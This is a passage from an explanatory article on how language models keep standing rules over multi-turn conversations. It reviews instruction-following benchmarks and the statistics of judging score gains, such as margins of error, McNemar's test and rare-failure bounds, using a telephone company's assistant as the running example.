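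The difficulty of the constraints also affects how far scores can fall. Gemma 3 4B lost 93.5 points in the SEQUOR test that adds constraints, so it must have met its first constraint at turn 1 at least 93.5% of the time. Scores had far less room to fall in ComplexIF, where models failed two thirds of the single-constraint tasks. As in EvolIF, some of those failures were probably due to poor counting rather than forgetting the rule.

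ComplexIF would also miss any loss before turn four, because it has no shorter program-checked conversations. A comparison with IFBench, which supplied ComplexIF's constraint types but uses single messages, suggests such a loss. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench, and all seven scored 4 to 14 points lower on ComplexIF with only one constraint, even though some IFBench prompts have two. Gemma 4 31B fell from 51.0% to 38.6%. The topics and mix of constraints also differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

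The two benchmarks still rank these seven models similarly. The correlation of 0.82 mentioned earlier uses IFBench's prompt-level strict accuracy, and with IFBench's other three scores the correlation is between 0.93 and 0.96. On 300 prompts, the margin of error is more than five points either way, which is enough to explain why some models change places. Any drop in scores caused by a conversation seems to be roughly equal across these models.

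The remaining difference is who wrote the conversation history. ComplexIF's earlier responses come from two of the strongest models available, which probably obeyed most of the constraints, giving the tested model good examples to follow. In SEQUOR, the tested model's own mistakes stay in the input. This may be the main reason the results disagree, but that is conjecture because neither study varied the history.

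### What earlier responses do to later ones

Other researchers have varied the conversation history, though mostly without standing rules. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues, compares giving a model a complete instruction with revealing the same instruction in pieces over several messages. In one experiment, they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models tested did worse with only two pieces. The models' best results declined only slightly, but their results varied much more between attempts.

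The total number of requirements was the same either way, so piling up can't explain the loss, and the loss didn't require a long conversation. But the experiment concerns missing information. A model that has only half an instruction may guess the rest, answer too early and then stick to its answer. The telephone company's three rules are complete from the start, so this problem is more likely to affect the customer's request, such as when she mentions an unknown charge first and her change of contract two messages later.

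Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, investigated how much of this loss comes from the model's own responses. They took 2,973 finished conversations of this kind, kept the user messages, replaced every earlier response with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final response again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, and by 6.9 points in a subset of 264 conversations. Repeating the placeholder until it was as long as the original response produced almost the same gain, 6.8 points, so the gain isn't simply due to a shorter input.

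The researchers also replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the complete instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. The 63.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. Still, a few bad responses appear to cause most of the drop in performance. The five models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, so the effect isn't confined to old models.

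Good earlier responses can also help. Ye and colleagues ran part of Hy-MultiTurn with each model's own responses, with GPT-5.5's responses, and with GPT-5.5's responses stripped of their substance. In tests of easily overlooked constraints, GPT-5.5's responses helped, but the stripped versions did not. The researchers think good responses preserve such constraints by restating them. In tests where information changed during the conversation, models usually did better with either version of GPT-5.5's responses than with their own, which suggests that their own responses had been carrying outdated information forward. Both findings are consistent with the idea that ComplexIF's fixed history hides some of the decline.

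Even when the earlier responses in a conversation are good, a model can still respond worse than it would to the same request alone. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages on related topics. The earlier responses came from a strong GPT-4 model, and the last request made sense without them. A judge model then chose the better of the tested model's two responses. If the conversation had no effect, each would win half the time.

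For nine of the ten models, the response in the conversation won less than half of the comparisons. The win rate was 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B. Qwen3 8B was the exception, at 53.2%. The models had no standing rules to remember, and no rules piled up. In a separate check on versions of Olmo 3 7B, using earlier responses from a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, changed the win rates by at most two points.

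Graf and colleagues measured the general quality of responses, not whether they followed rules. A model might reasonably give a shorter answer when earlier turns have covered part of the subject, and a judge might prefer a longer one. The result therefore supports the view that response quality drops early in a conversation, but it doesn't show that models forget rules.

### Repeating the rules at the end

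If models lose track of rules over time, repeating the rules should help even when the number of rules stays the same. *MMMT-IF*, by researchers at Google and Stanford, provides the most direct evidence, although it tested models from 2024. Each of its 71 conversations has up to 20 turns and up to six instructions, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. Once given, an instruction applies for the rest of the conversation. The conversation history contains each model's own earlier responses.

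On average, three leading models followed 81% of the instructions at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20. Unlike a pass rate that requires every constraint, this share doesn't automatically fall when instructions are added. But most conversations received all six instructions between turns six and ten, so for the first half of a conversation, length and number rise together. The researchers then ran the test again with all current instructions repeated at the end of the input:

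| Model | Instructions followed | With all instructions repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

Repeating the instructions in one list raises scores by about 22 points on average. The same instructions applied in both runs, so their number can't explain the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently follow almost all of them together, so most of its failures did not come from having to combine rules. The researchers attribute the gain to models' difficulty finding instructions scattered through a conversation. That is plausible, but the repetition also grouped the instructions and stated each of them twice, and either change might help by itself.

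This result is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' finding that models met early and recent constraints equally often. Newer models may have become better at finding instructions, or the strong history in ComplexIF may have partly served as a reminder. Whichever explanation is right, reminders add little overhead, as VerIFY showed, and an operator can measure on its own conversations whether they help.

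### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the length of the conversation, the number of rules and the source of the history in one design, keeping the requests and rules the same throughout. They would give each model one, three or six rules that all apply from the first turn, and score its responses at turns 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. They should choose rules that models follow about 90% of the time at turn 1, so that there is room for a decline.

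Each conversation would have three versions. In the first, the tested model continues from its own responses. In the second, the earlier responses come from another model and obey every constraint. In the third, they also come from that other model but break the constraints as often as the tested model's own responses do. Placeholder responses like the "Acknowledged" in Li and colleagues' experiment would be less suitable, because they would break a rule about a closing sentence.

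| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Rules fade with time | Accuracy on a single constraint falls with length in all three versions |
| Earlier breaches lead to later ones | It falls when the history contains breaches, whoever wrote them, but not when the history obeys |
| Rules only pile up | It stays level, and additional constraints cost the same at every length |

The results could well show that both time and the number of rules matter. Researchers should therefore report the share of individual constraints met as well as the share of responses that meet them all. They should also run the design once with the rules in the system prompt. SEQUOR and ComplexIF's program-checked tasks both put the rules in user messages, so neither directly shows how long models keep following an operator's rules.

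## What a gain of several points amounts to

The telephone company's new model scored 92%, four points higher than the old one. Some of that gain may be due to chance. The value of any real improvement depends on how many rule violations it prevents and how those violations are spread across conversations.

### Sampling error on 541 prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a sample. If Zhou and colleagues had written another 541 prompts in the same way, some would have been easier or harder for a given model, and its score would have changed slightly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the usual size of such changes, called the standard error. When each prompt either passes or fails,

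standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the accuracy as a fraction and *n* is the number of prompts. At 85% on IFEval, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 541) = 0.015, or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 85% give or take 3 points. If researchers drew many such sets of prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on prompts of this kind.

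A comparison of two models involves two such errors. If the models answered separate sets of prompts,

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

When both models score near 85%, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 4 points. The margin shrinks as scores approach 100%. For the company's scores of 88% and 92%, it is 3.6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 7.6 points.

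These formulas assume that the items are independent. IFEval's 834 constraints come from 541 prompts, and a model that misreads a prompt may break all of that prompt's constraints, so the number of prompts is the safer sample size. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The problem is greater in conversation tests such as SEQUOR, whose 70,000 scored responses per model come from only 200 sets of questions.

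*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Understating the standard error by that much would be enough to make the company's gain look certain when it isn't.

### Counting the prompts on which two models differ

Two versions of a model normally answer the same prompts, which allows a sharper comparison. Prompts that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, therefore recommend a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the prompts on which the versions differ. If the new version wins *w* of these prompts and loses *l*, the test statistic is

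(*w* − *l*)² ÷ (*w* + *l*).

If the versions are equally good, each of these prompts is like a coin toss, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a model rises from 85% to 88% on IFEval, a net gain of 16 prompts:

| Prompts won | Prompts lost | Statistic | Chance of a net change this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 256 ÷ 44 = 5.8 | 2% |
| 60 | 44 | 256 ÷ 104 = 2.5 | 14% |

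Only the first result is convincing, although both would have the same published scores. A developer who reports only two percentages leaves out the numbers readers need to tell which result occurred.

If both versions answered the same 541 prompts, the company's gain from 88% to 92% passes the test however their failures overlap. The old version failed 65 prompts and the new one 43, so they can differ on at most 108, and the statistic for a net gain of 22 is at least about 4.5. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a four-point gain this close to 100%, but the test doesn't rule out a difference in how the developer ran the two versions.

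Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, used the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. These are their IFEval results for Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 74.9%:

| Change | Prompts lost | Prompts won | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1 | 2 | 75.0% |
| One processor instead of eight | 19 | 17 | 74.5% |
| Different type of processor | 17 | 17 | 74.9% |
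| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 23 | 30 | 76.2% |
| Model compressed to 4-bit numbers | 50 | 29 | 71.0% |

In theory, the first three changes make no difference, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. A tiny difference can change a word and then the rest of the response. Changing the processor changed the verdict on 34 prompts but left the score the same, so an operator would learn very little from seeing the new version fix one particular prompt.

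The 8-bit model's apparent gain of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, but the 4-bit model's loss of 3.9 points probably isn't. Software faults can lower scores far more. A 4-bit version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 12.8% instead of 89.1%, apparently because of a bug in the program that ran it.

Miller also calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time. By the same formula, IFEval can detect a difference of about four points with the same reliability.

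### The same arithmetic for MultiChallenge

MultiChallenge has only 273 conversations, so its margins are wider. A score near 60% has a margin of about six points either way. The difference between two such scores has a margin of more than eight points, assuming the scores are independent. On the 69 conversations that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues wrote to test instruction retention, a single score near 60% has a margin of almost 12 points.

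In Gupta and Siegel's published ranking for the revised test, the top three models were less than 2.5 points apart, too close to tell which is best. A paired comparison might show this, but it would require the verdicts on each conversation.

Large gaps within a category can still be informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point lead over o1-preview on retention exceeds the margin of 16 points, but its four-point lead on the whole test could easily be due to chance. The 69 retention conversations are therefore more useful than the full set of 273 for choosing between these two models when standing rules matter.

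### Settings that move a score by as much as a new model

Even a difference too large to be luck may come from how the tester ran or scored the model. These changes left the model itself untouched:

| What changed | Model and test | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most to least strict of the four IFEval scores | GPT-4, IFEval | 76.9% → 85.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Strict to loose scoring, prompt level | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 72.5% → 77.1% | Varshney and Yadav |
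| Reasoning effort from low to high | GPT-OSS 120B, ComplexIF | 12.7% → 23.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| Reasoning from off to on | Qwen3.5 9B, ComplexIF | 16.0% → 28.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Nothing (test repeated) | Llama 3.1 8B, conversations with changing rules | 29.0% → 25.0% | Varshney and Yadav |

Changing the judge model can add several more points. Reasoning effort has the largest effects in the table, but raising it makes responses slower and more expensive. At high effort, GPT-OSS 120B wrote an average of 4,088 tokens per response, compared with 767 at low effort. A company that needs quick, cheap replies may run its assistant at a lower effort setting than the one used for the announced score.

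The last row is surprising because Varshney and Yadav used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and should give the same response every time. They attribute the variation to small rounding differences that build up over the turns of a conversation. The untrained model lost four points between two tests on the same 300 conversations. That drop also accounts for some of the gap between the two training runs described earlier, which gained 8 and 19 points over the untrained model. Varshney and Yadav therefore compared models only within the same run.

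Most developers don't use greedy decoding, but let the model choose among probable tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered models, ran each benchmark three times, changing only the random seed. On an Arabic version of IFEval, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.9 points. With that spread, two single runs of the same model could easily differ by up to 2.5 points. On a test with only 100 questions, the standard deviation reached 4.2 points for one model.

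Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated identical evaluations of agents ten times and found that results still varied at temperature zero, in some cases more than at higher temperatures. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can shift its average score.

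Running each prompt several times and averaging the results is better than running it once, but it reduces only the randomness in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this from the luck in the choice of questions, which repetition doesn't reduce. In an example Miller works out, answering every question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repetitions reduces it by more than two thirds. A hundred runs of IFEval would measure a model's accuracy on those 541 prompts very precisely, but the uncertainty from the choice of prompts would remain.

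The way developers choose the prompts can also exaggerate a gain. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of particularly challenging prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. With more than about 65 prompts, luck alone would rarely produce such a gap. But suppose a developer collects prompts that the old model failed and counts those same failures in the old model's score. Some of the failures were bad luck, and the old model would pass those prompts on a second attempt. A new model that is no better would then appear better. To avoid this, the developer has to run the old model again on the chosen prompts.

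### What three points can do over twenty turns

Small gains can matter a great deal when a rule has to hold throughout a conversation. If a model obeys every rule in 95% of its responses, and its failures are independent, it will get through 36% of 20-turn conversations without a breach (0.95²⁰). At 98%, the share is 67% (0.98²⁰), almost twice as high.

The gain is very different if failures are concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose that 5% of customers ask for something that makes the assistant break a rule in every response, and all other conversations go perfectly. The per-turn average is still 95%, but 95% of conversations are clean, and raising the average to 98% adds only three points to that share. At the other extreme, no conversation has more than one breach. At 95% per turn, a 20-turn conversation has one breach on average, so every conversation has exactly one and none is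 clean.

| How breaches are spread | Clean conversations at 95% per turn | Clean conversations at 98% per turn | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one per conversation | 0% | 60% | 60 |
| Independently | 36% | 67% | 31 |
| All in the same conversations | 95% | 98% | 3 |

The same three-point improvement in the per-turn average can therefore raise an operator's share of conversations with no rule violations by anywhere from 3 to 60 points, and the average alone doesn't show how much.

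Real failures seem to be partly concentrated in the same conversations or responses. In SysBench, the share of conversations without a failure was a few points higher than independence would predict. Single responses show a similar pattern. On ComplexIF's judged tasks, models met 90.6% of criteria on average, and tasks averaged 6.8 criteria. If failures were independent, a model at that average would pass about 51% of such tasks. The 14 models passed between 53.0% and 76.5%. Clustering explains only part of the difference, because some models met more than 90.6% of criteria and the number of criteria varies by task.

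A constant rate per turn is also a simplification. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, the share of current constraints that Llama 3.1 8B obeyed fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. An operator would see fewer breaches than the average suggests if customers usually leave after two turns, and more if conversations are long.

### Failures too rare for a benchmark to find

Some rules allow almost no exceptions. If the assistant must never promise a refund, the company may want it to comply in at least 99.9% of conversations. Even a perfect score on a benchmark of ordinary size can't show that it does.

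If a model breaks a rule in a fraction *f* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 69 (MultiChallenge, retention) | 4.2% | 42,000 |
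| 273 (MultiChallenge) | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 541 (IFEval) | 0.55% | 5,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A model that breaks a rule in one of every thousand conversations, on average, has a 58% chance of completing 541 trials without a breach. Supporting a claim of 99.9% compliance takes about 3,000 trials with no breaches, or about 4,700 with one.

The trials also have to resemble the conversations the company will have. Running 100 test conversations 30 times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials here, because a request that reliably causes a breach may be missing from all 100. If the company uses a judge model to identify breaches, it also has to correct for the model's errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a method by Feng and colleagues for doing this when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

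### Reading one announcement

Announcements rarely include all the numbers these calculations need. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers* reports that OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime-1.5 was seven percent better at following instructions in internal testing. Without the original score, "seven percent" is ambiguous. If the score started at 60%, it could have risen to 67% (seven percentage points) or 64.2% (a seven percent relative increase).

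OpenAI gave more detail about the next version, GPT-Realtime-2, in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* reports that it scored 13.8% higher than gpt-realtime-1.5 on Audio MultiChallenge, a spoken test related to MultiChallenge. The newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, gives the scores as 34.7% for the older model and 48.5% for the newer one, so the 13.8 is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is 40%. This gain could matter to the telephone company if it wants its assistant to answer calls.

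The 13.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to luck. About 100 conversations would be enough to make it convincing, even if the two models had answered different questions. With 273 conversations, as in the text version, the margin of error would be about eight points.

The settings are a bigger concern. OpenAI obtained the higher score at "xhigh", the highest of five levels of reasoning effort, but the default is "low", the second lowest. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, moving from low to high effort raised GPT-OSS 120B's score by ten points. Although that was a different model on a different test, it shows that effort alone can change a score by almost as much as OpenAI announced. A company that keeps the default, perhaps because callers won't wait for an answer, can't count on gaining 13.8 points.

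More reasoning may not improve everything, either. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1% with minimal reasoning and 95.3% with high reasoning on a test of how well voice models handle pauses and interruptions. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Instruction retention is only one of four abilities that Audio MultiChallenge tests, so a model could gain many points by getting better at remembering facts about the user rather than at following standing rules. On τ-Voice, which simulates customer service calls, GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8% of tasks across three industries.

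The failure rate fell from 65.3% to 51.5%, a reduction of about a fifth. Hard tests exaggerate how often a model fails in ordinary use, so the company shouldn't expect half of its calls to go wrong. But it can't convert the score into a rate of overlong replies or unauthorized promises. The announcement is a good reason to test the new model at the effort level the company would pay for, but not to drop any safeguards.

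### What the company would have to measure

To compare two versions, the company can use a private set of conversations like the one suggested earlier, with the system prompt and settings its customers get. Suppose it has 300 conversations, and the versions differ on 30 of them. The new version would have to do better on at least 21 of the 30 for the evidence to be convincing, which is a net gain of 12 conversations, or four points. If the versions differ more often, the company needs a larger gain or more conversations.

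An evaluation should run each conversation several times but count it as one item, because four runs of 300 conversations don't produce 1,200 independent results. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations from the output of common evaluation programs.

Conversations that both versions always pass make the test longer without helping the comparison. Kübler and colleagues cut a test of 12,032 questions almost in half by removing those that a model always passed or always failed. The shorter test still contained 86% of the questions on which the original model and a compressed version differed. The company could likewise focus on conversations that its assistant sometimes gets wrong. But a score on those conversations would not estimate how often customers will see a breach. The company needs a random sample of real conversations for that.

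The operator should count breaches of each rule separately in the random sample and record the share of conversations with no breach. Measuring that share directly avoids having to assume that failures are independent. If most breaches occur in a few conversations, staff can look at what those customers asked for and may be able to fix the problem by changing the system prompt.

The company also has to decide in advance how many breaches of each rule it can accept. It can set a strict standard for the word limit and the closing sentence, because a program can check every response and 3,000 conversations may take less than a day to collect. The billing-only rule is much more expensive to check because people have to read the responses. If the company can pay for only 300 readings and finds no breach, it can claim a failure rate below about 1%. In a million conversations a month, that still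 allows up to 10,000 in which the assistant gives advice it shouldn't.
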